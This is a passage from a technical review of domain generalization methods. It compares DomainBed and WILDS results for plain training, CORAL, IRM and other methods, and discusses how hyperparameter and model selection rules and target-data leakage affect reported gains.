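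## Benchmark comparisons under equal conditions

The theorems don't establish how often a method will beat plain training on real data. For years, the published experiments were unreliable evidence too, because researchers tested their methods on different datasets and with different networks. Some didn't explain how they had chosen their hyperparameters, so they may have used the target data to choose them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a software testbed, to test many methods with the same procedure.

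### How DomainBed compares methods

DomainBed uses seven image datasets, each with several domains. Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST consist of handwritten digits, which are rotated by a different angle in each domain of Rotated MNIST. The domains of PACS are art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. Office-Home and DomainNet also vary the style of depiction, VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and Terra Incognita consists of camera-trap pictures from Beery and colleagues. Each domain is used in turn as the target while a method trains on the other domains in the same dataset.

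For every method and target domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random settings of the hyperparameters and trained a network with each. On the five datasets without digits, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a common image classifier with 50 layers. They set aside a fifth of each domain's images for choosing among the 20 networks. The results below come from training-domain validation, which picks the network with the highest accuracy on the images set aside from the training domains. (DomainBed also includes two other selection rules, a subject for the next section.)

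Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz then repeated the whole study three times with new hyperparameters, starting weights and data splits, because one lucky search can put a method ahead. The July 2020 preprint covers nine methods and 45,900 trained networks, and the version presented at ICLR in 2021 covers fourteen methods and 58,000.

### The main results

The table gives the average target accuracy over the seven datasets, in percent, for the nine methods that appear in both versions.

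| Method | What it adds to plain training | Preprint (2020) | ICLR version (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | Matches the mean and covariance of features | 67.2 | 67.5 |
| Mixup | Trains on blends of examples from two domains | 67.1 | 66.7 |
| Plain training | Nothing | 67.0 | 66.6 |
| MLDG | Uses some training domains as stand-ins for unseen ones | 66.8 | 66.7 |
| MMD | Matches feature distributions by another measure | 66.8 | 63.3 |
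| DANN | Trains features that hide the domain from a second network | 66.4 | 66.1 |
| C-DANN | Does the same within each class | 66.1 | 65.6 |
| IRM | Penalizes features that need a different classifier in each domain | 66.0 | 65.4 |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to domains with large errors | 65.5 | 64.8 |

Under training-domain validation, the largest average lead over plain training in either version was 0.9 points, by CORAL in the ICLR version. Under another selection rule, CORAL led by 1.8 points in that version, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that no improvement over plain training was statistically significant. They advised practitioners to use either plain training or CORAL.

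The order of the other methods is less reliable. MMD dropped from the middle of the preprint's ranking to last place in the ICLR version, mainly because its accuracy on DomainNet fell from 39.4 to 23.4 percent. The second figure has a standard error of 9.5 points. DomainNet also accounts for most of IRM's deficit in the preprint, where IRM scored 35.7 percent on that dataset and plain training scored 41.2 percent. Over the other six datasets, the two differ by about 0.2 points.

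In the preprint, all nine methods scored within half a point of each other on Colored MNIST and within 0.2 points on Rotated MNIST. Including these two digit datasets in the average makes the differences between methods on the other five look smaller. IRM's inventors designed Colored MNIST to test it, but even IRM scored only 51.8 percent there, because training-domain validation favors networks that use the color.

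### Why the baseline had looked weak

The preprint also compares plain training with the best results in earlier papers. On PACS, the best earlier average was 84.5 percent and tuned plain training reached 85.7. On Office-Home, the figures were 65.5 and 67.5. A method that had seemed to beat plain training could therefore be worse than well-tuned plain training.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected four causes. They used a larger network than most earlier work on PACS and VLCS, which used ResNet-18. They used strong data augmentation (random crops, flips and color changes). They tuned the hyperparameters carefully. On Rotated MNIST, they also had more data, because earlier studies had built every domain from the same 1,000 digits, while DomainBed divides the full set among the domains. This also keeps digits in the target domain from appearing in training at another angle.

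The ICLR version tests the first two causes. Replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 raised average accuracy by 3.7 points. That average includes the digit datasets, where the network stayed the same, so the other five datasets averaged a gain of about 5 points. Augmentation added about 0.5 points overall, but nearly 5 on Terra Incognita. The networks had already seen augmented images during pretraining, which may have reduced the gain from augmentation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not isolate the effect of careful tuning in the same way.

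By the time of the ICLR version, a newer method called RSC, which suppresses the features a network relies on most, had a published score of 87.8 percent on PACS. Plain training scored 85.5 percent, so it no longer held the record on every dataset, but its average over four datasets was still slightly higher, at 81.9 percent against 81.6 for the best competitor on each. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran RSC in DomainBed, it scored 85.2 percent on PACS. Most of RSC's published lead may have come from differences in set-up, although their hyperparameter search could have missed a good setting for it.

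### How much a tie can establish

An equal comparison can show that a method's published advantage disappears when the baseline gets the same network, data and tuning effort, but not that the method can never win. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that a negative result holds only for a particular set-up, and that some methods might beat plain training with a better implementation. They also note that most of the methods become something like plain training at certain settings, for instance when a penalty has a weight of zero. A successful search over settings can therefore bring a method up to the baseline even if the method's distinctive component contributes nothing.

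According to the preprint, the domains in every dataset except Colored MNIST change what the images look like but probably not the correct label for a given image. Ahuja and colleagues found no clear advantage for IRM under covariate shift, which is close to this situation. Ties on six of the seven datasets are therefore roughly what the theory predicts, and they are weak evidence about problems where the correct label for an input changes between domains. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) proves that, in one setting of that kind, pooling the domains is suboptimal and plain training that also uses information about the domain can do strictly better.

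Average accuracy can also hide a difference that matters to users. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* compares two predictors. One has an error rate of 30 percent in every domain, while the other makes no errors in half the domains and has an error rate of 50 percent in the rest. Plain training selects the second because its average error is lower, at 25 percent, but a hospital that needs acceptable results everywhere might prefer the first. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also warns against comparing methods by average performance alone.

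Even DomainBed's rules allow information about the target domain to leak in. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) identifies the hyperparameter search range as one possible source of leakage and recommends evaluating algorithms on several target domains.

Plain training can match the best available method and still perform poorly. In the preprint, it classified only 47.2 percent of the Terra Incognita pictures correctly. Nobody has established the highest achievable score, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz question whether much better results are possible on some of these datasets, since a network trained on photographs may have no way to learn what a cartoon looks like.

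### Penalties that raise the training loss

The weak-baseline explanation accounts for the inflated gains in earlier papers, but it doesn't explain why the extra ingredients helped so little once everything else was equal. Sener and Koltun (2023), in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, propose that many methods do narrow the gap between training and target domains but lose more than they gain by fitting the training domains worse. Their argument begins with an identity. If $R_{train}$ is a predictor's average loss on the training domains and $R_{target}$ its loss on the target, then

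$$R_{target}(f)=R_{train}(f)+\big[R_{target}(f)-R_{train}(f)\big].$$

A penalty is meant to shrink the bracketed gap. If it raises the first term by more than it reduces the gap, the target loss goes up.

They looked for this pattern in published results from WILDS, a benchmark of shifts that occur in practice. CORAL had a smaller gap than plain training on seven of the nine problems, but plain training had a better target score on seven of the nine. Three of the problems show how the terms can combine. All scores are percentages, and higher is better.

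| Problem | Method | Score on training domains | Score on target | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product reviews | Plain training | 57.3 | 53.8 | 3.5 |
| | CORAL | 55.1 | 52.9 | 2.2 |
| Completing computer code | Plain training | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |
| | CORAL | 70.6 | 65.9 | 4.7 |
| Detecting tumors in tissue | Plain training | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| | CORAL | 95.4 | 59.5 | 35.9 |

The first two problems fit the explanation. On product reviews, CORAL narrowed the gap between training-domain and target scores by 1.3 points but lost 2.2 points on the training domains, so it scored 0.9 points below plain training on the target. The tumor problem doesn't fit, because CORAL did better than plain training on the training domains and much worse on the target, but scores on that problem vary a lot between runs.

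Sener and Koltun's remedy is to minimize the penalty only among solutions that also minimize the training loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \text{Penalty}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta\in\arg\min_{\theta'} \mathcal L(\theta').$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $\mathcal L$ is the training loss. A large network can usually fit its training data in many ways, so the penalty can still affect which solution training finds. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a deep network, so the algorithm instead limits how far each update may stray from the gradient of the training loss. The limit shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$ at step $t$, so the penalty has the most influence early on and the method gradually becomes plain training.

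The new optimizer raised CORAL's target score on each of seven WILDS problems, and CORAL then beat plain training on five of them. In DomainBed, the optimizer raised CORAL's average from 67.5 to 68.2 percent. It also raised the average of VREx, which penalizes differences in loss between domains, from 65.6 to 67.7, compared with 66.6 for plain training. More than half of VREx's gain came from DomainNet, where its accuracy rose from 33.6 to 41.8 percent, just above plain training's 40.9. IRM and group DRO also lost the most on DomainNet, so their penalties may have kept those networks from fitting it.

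These gains support the diagnosis, but they could have another cause, because the optimizer also discourages updates that reveal which domain they came from. On the tumor problem, CORAL's target score rose from 59.5 to 75.2 percent with almost no change on the training domains, so lower training loss probably doesn't explain that gain. The optimizer is also slow because it needs a separate gradient for each domain. One pass through the tumor data took 72 minutes, compared with 19 for ordinary CORAL.

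The remedy assumes, as Sener and Koltun state, that good performance on the training domains doesn't conflict with good performance on the target. The two do conflict in the blurry photographs example, so a method that requires the lowest training loss will keep relying on the background. For the same reason, that requirement would rule out IRM's success on Colored MNIST.

### Methods as limits on model complexity

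Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) argue instead, in *Finding lost DG*, that the methods differ mainly in how strongly they restrict the trained model's complexity, and that the method of restriction matters less. A very flexible model can fit peculiarities of the training domains, while a very restricted one can't fit even the features that would transfer.

They support this with a bound on the expected loss in a new domain. It assumes that all domains are independent draws from one distribution over domains and that the loss lies between 0 and 1. With $n$ training domains and $m$ examples from each, the following holds for every predictor $f$ in a class $\mathcal F$, with probability at least $1-2\delta$:

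$$L(f)\le \hat L(f)+2\mathcal R_{mn}(\mathcal F)+2\mathcal R_{n}(\mathcal F)+3\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2mn}}+3\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

$L(f)$ is the expected loss in a new domain and $\hat L(f)$ is the average training loss. The Rademacher complexity $\mathcal R$ measures how well the model class can fit random noise. The usual bound for a single domain has only the terms that depend on the total number of examples. The additional terms here depend on the number of domains, which is usually small, so the risk of overfitting is higher and the best model for a new domain should be simpler than the best model for familiar ones.

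The bound is too loose to predict actual error rates. With three training domains and $\delta=0.05$, the last term alone is about 2.4, although the loss can't exceed 1. But the bound does suggest that the best classifier for unseen domains is simpler than the best one for familiar domains. Li and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers on features from a fixed, pretrained network. A single number controls the complexity of such a classifier, so they could try a wide range of values. On all six datasets, the best setting for unseen domains was more restrictive than the best for familiar ones.

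They then trained small two-layer networks with plain training and seven other methods, including CORAL, IRM and RSC, using five random settings for each. Accuracy on unseen domains depended on the measured complexity of the trained network, and different settings of one method could give quite different results. They also saved checkpoints every 300 steps during a single plain training run. These covered similar ranges of complexity and accuracy, with accuracy varying by about 6 points on PACS. Stopping plain training at the right moment could therefore matter about as much as changing the method.

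For the networks, this evidence is correlational, and the networks were small and trained on fixed features. A ResNet-50 that learns its own features might behave differently. Li and colleagues also blame DomainBed's erratic rankings on too few search trials and repetitions, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that running more than 20 trials did not improve their results significantly.

The two explanations are partly compatible, since too strong a penalty can leave a model too simple to fit its training data, but they lead to different advice. Sener and Koltun don't want the training loss to rise at all, while Li and colleagues recommend stronger regularization than is needed for familiar domains, which will often raise that loss. If the complexity explanation is right, a new method should have to beat plain training with well-tuned regularization before its inventors credit any gain to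 invariance.

### Reruns from 2025 and 2026

More recent comparisons mostly agree with DomainBed about the older methods. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 83.8 percent on PACS for plain training, 83.5 for CORAL and 81.1 for IRM. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) tests methods on data from phone motion sensors instead of images. In one of its two settings, no alternative training objective was significantly better than plain training and several were significantly worse. In the other, none differed significantly from plain training. The best alternative was ERM++, a more carefully tuned form of plain training, and its lead of 0.8 points in the first setting could have been due to chance.

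Papers on newer methods often report larger gains. In the PACS comparison just mentioned, a method called GMoE reached 87.3 percent, but it also changes the network's architecture, so the gain may not come from the training objective. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) introduces a method that beat plain training by 2.7 points on VLCS, 3.5 on DomainNet and 5.9 on Terra Incognita. Yet *ODP-Bench* (2025) concludes that no current algorithm has shown a significant improvement over plain training.

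The information bottleneck from the previous section gives one reason to be cautious about published leads. Its inventors reported 56.4 percent on Terra Incognita for plain training with a bottleneck, about 10 points above DomainBed's figure of 46.1 for plain training alone. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran both and got 50.3 percent with the bottleneck and 49.0 without it, which reduced the lead to 1.3 points. On Office-Home, the bottleneck was 1.5 points behind plain training.

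Gupta and Sethi (2026), in *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature-Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization*, show how easily a code detail can produce differences of this size. In 384 runs on four DomainBed datasets, they tested a method that rescales each training domain's features by a learned number. It scored 1.6 points below plain training on average and scored lower on all four datasets. With only four datasets, the smallest p-value their main statistical test can produce is 0.125, so no difference, however large, could have been statistically significant.

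They also ran the method's code with the learned scaling and all its extra losses switched off. This version scored about 1.7 points below plain training, so the deficit probably came from how the code trains the network. It passes each domain through the network separately and makes extra passes that alter the running averages used to normalize activations. A researcher who compared only the full method with plain training could easily have blamed the learned scaling.

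### Results on text

IRM does much better in a recent comparison on text. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* plants shortcuts in book reviews, news articles and film descriptions, for example by inserting a word that usually matches the label. The shortcut is more reliable in one training domain than in the other, and its link to the label reverses in the target domain. IRM had higher target accuracy than plain training in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data.

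These shortcuts, like the one in Colored MNIST, are close to the ideal case for IRM. The paper also includes a more natural example, in which a classifier identifies people's professions from their biographies and can use gender as a shortcut. IRM raised average accuracy from 43 to 79 percent over ten pairs of professions. The association between gender and profession is real, but the researchers resampled the data so that its strength differed between the training domains and its direction reversed in the target. IRM helped less when the researchers used actors' names as a shortcut in film reviews. On a mixture of ordinary and altered reviews, a weak penalty raised accuracy from 73.9 to 74.5 percent, while a strong one reduced the model's reliance on the names but lowered accuracy to 70.4 percent.

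IRM has had less success with domains that occur naturally in text. According to the paper's review of earlier work, IRM had no consistent advantage on the natural shifts in WILDS, and it helped little in judging whether one sentence follows from another when the domains were genres of writing. It did better on that task when researchers built the domains to differ in a known bias.

The text experiments also differ from DomainBed in how they treat the two methods. Both methods trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed language model, with the same learning rate. But the researchers chose the strength of IRM's penalty by its accuracy under the reversed shortcut, which is oracle selection, and plain training has no corresponding setting to adjust. In that search, plain training scored higher than IRM in all twelve cases where a hidden common cause had produced the shortcut, although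 IRM scored higher in all three such cases in the main results.

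## Choosing a model without data from the target domain

A hyperparameter search produces many candidate models, which differ in learning rate, penalty strength or the step at which training stopped, and the developer has to choose one. In ordinary supervised learning, the developer scores every candidate on held-out data and keeps the best. The scores are informative because the held-out data come from the same distribution as the data the model will later be used on. In domain generalization, the developer has no data from the target domain and can score the candidates only on other domains. The candidate that does best on those may do badly in the target domain.

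Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that much confusion came from treating model selection as a detail of experimental design. Choosing hyperparameters means learning them from data, which is at least as hard as fitting the model because any weight in a network could be called a hyperparameter. Like training, it therefore needs an assumption about how the target domain resembles the training domains. They consider a method incomplete without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters and want its inventors to supply one.

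As with training methods, no selection rule can be right for every target. In *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this for checkpoints, the copies of a network saved during training. They take two checkpoints that disagree about some input and construct one target domain where only the first is right and another where only the second is. These targets are artificial, and the proof does not exclude rules that work when the shift has some known structure.

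### Three selection rules

DomainBed includes three rules for choosing a model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz explain them using training domains A, B and C and a target domain D. They split each domain into a large part and a small part, and set the small part aside for selection.

Pooled validation, called training-domain validation in the previous section, is the selection rule used for the DomainBed results there. It keeps the model with the highest accuracy on the small parts of A, B and C combined. The assumption is that images from D are distributed similarly to the training images.

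Leave-one-domain-out validation trains three models with each setting, each on two of the domains A, B and C, and tests each model on the domain left out. It then picks the setting with the highest average accuracy and uses it to train a final model on all three domains. This assumes that A, B, C and the target domain D are all drawn from one distribution over domains, so that success on a left-out training domain predicts success on D. The test resembles the real task more closely, but comparing the settings takes three times as many training runs. The best setting for training on two domains also may not be the best for three.

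Oracle selection trains models on A, B and C but scores them on the small part of D. With unlimited access, a developer could train on D, so DomainBed allows one query for each of a method's 20 settings, always with the last checkpoint. It then reports the chosen model's accuracy on the large part of D. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider this useful for studying a method that still lacks a good selection rule, but not valid as a benchmark. The scores can be too high, because target data was used to choose the model, or too low, because the limit rules out earlier checkpoints. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried limiting the number of target images instead of the number of queries, but the results varied too much.

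The blurry photographs of cows and camels show how the rules can pick different models. Suppose one candidate model uses the background and the other uses shape. Pooled validation picks the background model, which scores 85 percent to the shape model's 75. Leave-one-domain-out validation also picks the background model, because it scores 80 and 90 percent on the two countries, while the shape model scores 75 on both. Neither rule tests the models on photographs where the background is misleading. Oracle selection would pick the shape model for the coast and the background model for the fog.

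In the DomainBed preprint, plain training averaged 67.0 percent accuracy under pooled validation and 63.8 percent under leave-one-domain-out validation. Most of the gap comes from Colored MNIST, where accuracy fell from 52.0 to 34.2 percent. Over the other six datasets, the averages are 69.5 and 68.7 percent. When the target is one of the two Colored MNIST domains with a similar link between color and label, the two remaining domains have opposite links. Each model trains on one of them and is validated on the other, so leave-one-domain-out validation probably favors settings that make a network learn very little. IRM has an additional problem there, because its penalty compares domains and is useless when a model trains on only one.

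### How the rule changes the verdict on IRM

The table shows how IRM and plain training compare in the preprint under each rule, in percent.

| Selection rule | IRM, Colored MNIST | Plain training, Colored MNIST | IRM, all seven datasets | Plain training, all seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | 51.8 | 52.0 | 66.0 | 67.0 |
| Leave one domain out | 36.3 | 34.2 | 62.9 | 63.8 |
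| Oracle selection | 70.2 | 58.5 | 69.2 | 68.9 |

On Colored MNIST, IRM matches plain training under pooled validation and beats it by almost 12 points under oracle selection. The difference comes from the domain with the reversed colors, where both methods score about 10 percent under pooled validation, but IRM scores 65.2 percent and plain training 30.0 percent under oracle selection. All the selection rules are applied to the same 20 settings, so the search had already produced IRM networks that mostly ignored color. Pooled validation did not select them because networks that use color score higher on the training domains. To benefit from IRM here, a developer needs target data or advance knowledge that the link between color and label will change.

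Oracle selection also puts IRM slightly ahead in the average over all seven datasets, but this lead depends entirely on Colored MNIST. The other six are Rotated MNIST, VLCS, PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet, in that order:

$$\text{IRM:}\quad \frac{97.9+77.1+84.6+67.2+50.9+36.0}{6}=\frac{413.7}{6}\approx 69.0$$

$$\text{Plain training:}\quad \frac{98.1+77.8+87.1+67.1+52.7+41.6}{6}=\frac{424.4}{6}\approx 70.7$$

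Plain training is 1.8 points ahead on everything except Colored MNIST. In the rerun for the ICLR version, IRM with oracle selection still led plain training on Colored MNIST, 67.7 percent to 57.8, but trailed it on average across all seven datasets, 66.9 percent to 68.7.

Oracle selection also improves plain training. It raises the average in the preprint by 1.9 points, which is more than any method there gained over plain training under pooled validation. On Terra Incognita, plain training goes from 47.2 to 52.7 percent. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz take this as a sign that better selection rules might help, though some of the gain may be impossible to get without target data.

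### How target data enter the choice

Comparing a method tuned on the target with a baseline tuned without it is unfair, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask researchers to label oracle results clearly. Studies differ in how they choose models. According to *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognizing human activities from sensor data, most studies in that field use pooled validation. *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) uses oracle selection on Colored MNIST and pooled validation on Office-Home, so it chooses models with target data on only one of the two datasets. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) chooses its own model without target labels in one comparison and notes that all its competitors used those labels to report their best accuracy.

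Researchers can also get information about the target domain without a formal query. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts it as leakage when a researcher looks at target images before setting a hyperparameter, or adjusts a method to improve its published benchmark score. The book suggests that benchmarks could publish only the ranking of methods, because the scores carry information about the target.

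*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* measures how much oracle selection can raise accuracy on DomainNet and NICO++, a collection of photographs whose domains are contexts such as grass, water and autumn. Choosing the setting with the highest target accuracy gave results 0.07 to 1.26 points higher than choosing by pooled validation. When a single setting had to serve three target domains, this advantage shrank by 35 to 79 percent, since a setting that happens to suit one target seldom suits all three. The paper treats the whole difference as possible leakage, but some of it is probably luck, because the reported test accuracy was also used to choose the setting.

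### The best of 20 equal settings

A small example shows how large that luck can be. Suppose that 20 hyperparameter settings are equally good, with a true accuracy of $\mu$, and that each measured accuracy has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest of the 20 measurements is then, on average,

$$\mathbb E\Big[\max_{1\le i\le 20}\,(\mu+\sigma Z_i)\Big]\approx \mu+1.87\,\sigma,$$

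where the $Z_i$ are independent standard normal variables. If the true accuracy is 60 percent and every setting gets its own 400 test pictures, $\sigma$ is about 2.4 points and the winner will appear to score 64.6 percent. On new pictures it will score 60 again. With 10 settings the factor is 1.54, and with 100 it is 2.51. Settings that share the same test pictures tend to have similar errors, which makes the bias smaller.

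A researcher who tries 20 versions of a new method on the target domain, but only one version of plain training, could report a gain of 4.6 points even if the two methods are equally good. DomainBed guards against this by trying the same number of settings for each method and using different images to choose a model and to report its accuracy.

Noise in the selection score can also lead a search to a worse setting. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, show that low variance in a selection score matters at least as much as low bias. They study model selection in general, but their result suggests a weakness of validating on held-out training domains. The held-out score may be closer to performance on the target domain, but it averages over only a few domains, each with its own noisy training run.

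For the same reason, a mismatch between validation and target doesn't prove that a rule is bad. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) tests programs that outline structures in medical images. In five of six searches, the setting with the best validation score was not the best on at least one outside test set. This would often happen by chance, because each search had several test sets and the scores were close. In one case, the better setting was ahead by only 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026) describes a more troubling case, in which selection on a held-out training domain passed over many models with target accuracies above 90 percent.

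### Scoring accuracy and domain discrepancy together

If accuracy on the training domains is an unreliable guide, a rule could add other evidence. Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, propose choosing the model with the lowest value of

$$L=\beta(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{class}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{disc}} .$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the classification loss on the pooled validation images. The discrepancy $L_{\text{disc}}$ measures how much the distribution of the model's features differs between the training domains. The number $\alpha$ sets the weight of the discrepancy, and $\beta$ adjusts for a difference in scale. Before applying the formula, the rule discards the models in each setting whose classification loss is in the lowest 5% or the highest 50%.

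Lyu and colleagues justify the formula with a theorem. For a fixed classifier, let $T(\Delta)$ be the smallest discrepancy between the training data and the unseen domain among all representations whose classification loss on the training data is at most $\Delta$. They prove that $T$ never rises as $\Delta$ grows, so requiring a lower loss either raises the smallest achievable discrepancy or leaves it unchanged. Because it may be unchanged, the theorem doesn't show that lowering the loss must conflict with lowering the discrepancy. It also concerns the discrepancy with the unseen domain, which nobody can measure when choosing a model, so the formula has to use the discrepancy among training domains instead.

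They tested the rule on 12 methods in DomainBed. For Colored MNIST, they used only the domain with the reversed colors as the target. The averages below, in percent, are over the 12 methods.

| Dataset | Methods that improved | Average with pooled validation | Average with the combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 7 of 12 | 84.4 | 84.0 |
| VLCS | 8 of 12 | 78.0 | 78.5 |
| Colored MNIST | 9 of 12 | 10.2 | 11.4 |

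On PACS, most methods improved, but the average fell because a few got much worse. C-DANN, for instance, dropped from 86.4 to 82.0 percent. On Colored MNIST, the best result was 15.6 percent, far below the 50 percent that guessing would give, so the networks selected by the rule still relied on color. Plain training was not among the 12 methods, so the experiment can't show whether better selection would help any of them beat it.

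Lyu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and $\beta$ to 1 by hand. They acknowledge that other datasets may need different values, that they have no automatic way to find those values, and that another measure of discrepancy might work better. A selection rule with its own hyperparameters also brings back the original problem, since someone has to choose them without target data.

Liu and colleagues use a different kind of extra evidence, how well a model's stated probabilities fit the validation data. They consider only checkpoints within half a point of the best validation accuracy. They chose this tolerance using validation data from PACS, then applied it to 360 training runs on Office-Home and Terra Incognita. The probabilities on the target improved, but average accuracy rose by only 0.21 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.06 to +0.50. The accuracy filter was essential because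 without it, choosing by calibration error (the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy) picked the network from before any fine-tuning, which was right about 2 percent of the time, in about 95 percent of the Office-Home runs.

### A rule frozen before its test

Trying many selection rules creates the same bias as trying many settings. If a researcher tests 20 rules on one benchmark and publishes the best, the target domains have influenced the choice of rule, even if each rule uses only data from the training domains. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, therefore developed a rule on some datasets and tested it on others.

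Zaveri first ran a simpler comparison on PACS and on product reviews from four categories. The comparison was between pooled validation and a score that gives equal weight to the average and the lowest accuracy over left-out training domains. With the stronger of two search algorithms, target accuracy was 0.12 points lower on PACS and 0.34 points lower on the reviews under the new score than under pooled validation. The interval for the difference excluded zero only on the reviews, where it ran from −0.65 to −0.05.

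The main study uses a fixed pool of 64 hyperparameter settings for each target. Zaveri measured the target accuracy of all 64 on VLCS and Office-Home, which together provide eight target domains, and used the results to design a new selection rule. Pooled validation was already hard to improve on, because the setting it chose averaged only 0.94 points below the best measured setting. Part of that gap must be luck, since the best of 64 noisy results looks better than it is. Choosing by average accuracy on left-out domains was worse, at 2.06 points below the best.

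The new rule combines the two approaches. It first keeps the 16 settings with the highest pooled validation scores, a set we can call $\mathcal C_{16}$. For each of these it trains models with one training domain left out at a time, and then it chooses

$$\hat c=\arg\max_{c\,\in\,\mathcal C_{16}}\ \frac13\sum_{s=1}^{3}\big[\bar A_s(c)-\mathrm{SD}_s(c)\big].$$

In this formula, $\bar A_s(c)$ is the average accuracy on the left-out domains for setting $c$ and random seed $s$, and $\mathrm{SD}_s(c)$ is the standard deviation of accuracy across those domains. The rule rewards settings that do well on every left-out domain. (All accuracies in the study give each class equal weight.)

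Zaveri then froze the rule, before training any model on the two test datasets. These were Terra Incognita, which has four camera locations, and SVIRO, which has synthetic images of the rear seats of ten car models. Each location and each car model served once as the target. Zaveri trained the frozen rule's choice and the pooled choice with five random seeds each and compared their average accuracies.

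| Test dataset | Target domains | Frozen rule minus pooled validation (points) | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | 4 | +0.444 | 2 | 2 |
| SVIRO | 10 | −0.251 | 3 | 7 |
| Both, with equal weight | 14 | +0.097 | 5 | 9 |

The 95 percent interval for the combined difference runs from −0.685 to +0.960 points. The average is close to zero, but the interval doesn't show that the two rules are equivalent, because it includes a loss of more than half a point and a gain of nearly one. A gain of one point would exceed every lead over plain training that DomainBed found under pooled validation. To establish equivalence, a researcher has to decide in advance which differences are too small to matter and then obtain an interval within those limits. Zaveri set no such limits, and this interval would have been too wide for a margin of half a point on either side.

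The result doesn't establish a general failure either. A fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as five wins and nine losses about 42 percent of the time. The sign of the average difference also depends on how the targets are weighted, and the difference would be −0.05 points if all 14 counted equally. The study tested only one frozen rule on two image datasets, using a ResNet-18 with most of its layers fixed and only 200 training steps. The interval describes variation among these 14 targets, which share much of their training data, and provides little evidence about other datasets.

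A better leave-one-domain-out score often did not lead to better performance on the target. For all 14 targets, the frozen rule chose a setting with a better leave-one-domain-out score than the one chosen by pooled validation, but only five of these settings did better on the target. The differences in target performance ranged from −4.27 points on one car model to +2.73 at one camera location. Training noise was also considerable. For 11 of the 14 targets, the frozen rule's choice did better with some random seeds and worse with others. The rule also needed 4,896 training runs on top of the 2,688 for pooled validation.

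In the test, the frozen rule won five times and lost three when it chose a setting that pooled validation had ranked between second and eighth, but it lost all six times when it chose a setting ranked lower. This suggested cutting the shortlist from 16 settings to eight. Zaveri later compared nine alternative rules on all four datasets, including one with the shorter list, which averaged 0.37 points below pooled validation. Only two of the nine beat pooled validation on average, the better one by 0.09 points. Zaveri also repeatedly picked the best rule on three datasets and applied it to the fourth. The rules picked this way averaged 0.43 points below pooled validation, and the one for VLCS lost 1.86 points.

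## Natural shifts and the methods that did help

One of the tests in DomainBed trains a classifier on paintings and cartoons and then uses it on sketches, which few people would do in practice. Koh and colleagues built the benchmark *WILDS* (2020) from ten datasets with shifts that arise when people put a model to use, such as a new hospital, a later year or another country. They chose the datasets with specialists in each field and kept only those on which plain training did clearly worse under the shift, so WILDS can't be used to estimate how common harmful shifts are.

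One of the ten, iWildCam, repeats the camera-trap problem on a larger scale. A model trained on pictures from more than 200 cameras has to identify which of 182 species a picture shows. The score is macro F1, which gives rare species the same weight as common ones. Plain training scored 47.0 on new pictures from the training cameras and 31.0 on pictures from other cameras. Camelyon17 is the tumor problem from Sener and Koltun's comparison. Plain training loses about 23 points of accuracy on it at a new hospital. The hospitals probably differ mostly in how they stain the tissue.

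A lower score on new data can also mean that the data are harder. Where they had enough data, Koh and colleagues checked this by adding examples from the target distribution to the training set. On satellite images from later years, a model trained with such examples classified land use correctly 48.6 percent of the time in its worst region, compared with 32.3 percent for a model trained without them. Most of the drop in score must therefore come from the shift.

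Koh and colleagues also trained models with CORAL, IRM and group DRO. They chose hyperparameters on separate shifted data, such as pictures from a third set of cameras, which should resemble the target more than data from the training domains does. Plain training still had the best score on eight of the ten datasets. One exception was iWildCam, where CORAL reached 32.8, closing about a ninth of the gap, while IRM fell to 15.1. The other was a collection of online comments with more informative labels, discussed below.

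### Accuracy on familiar and shifted data

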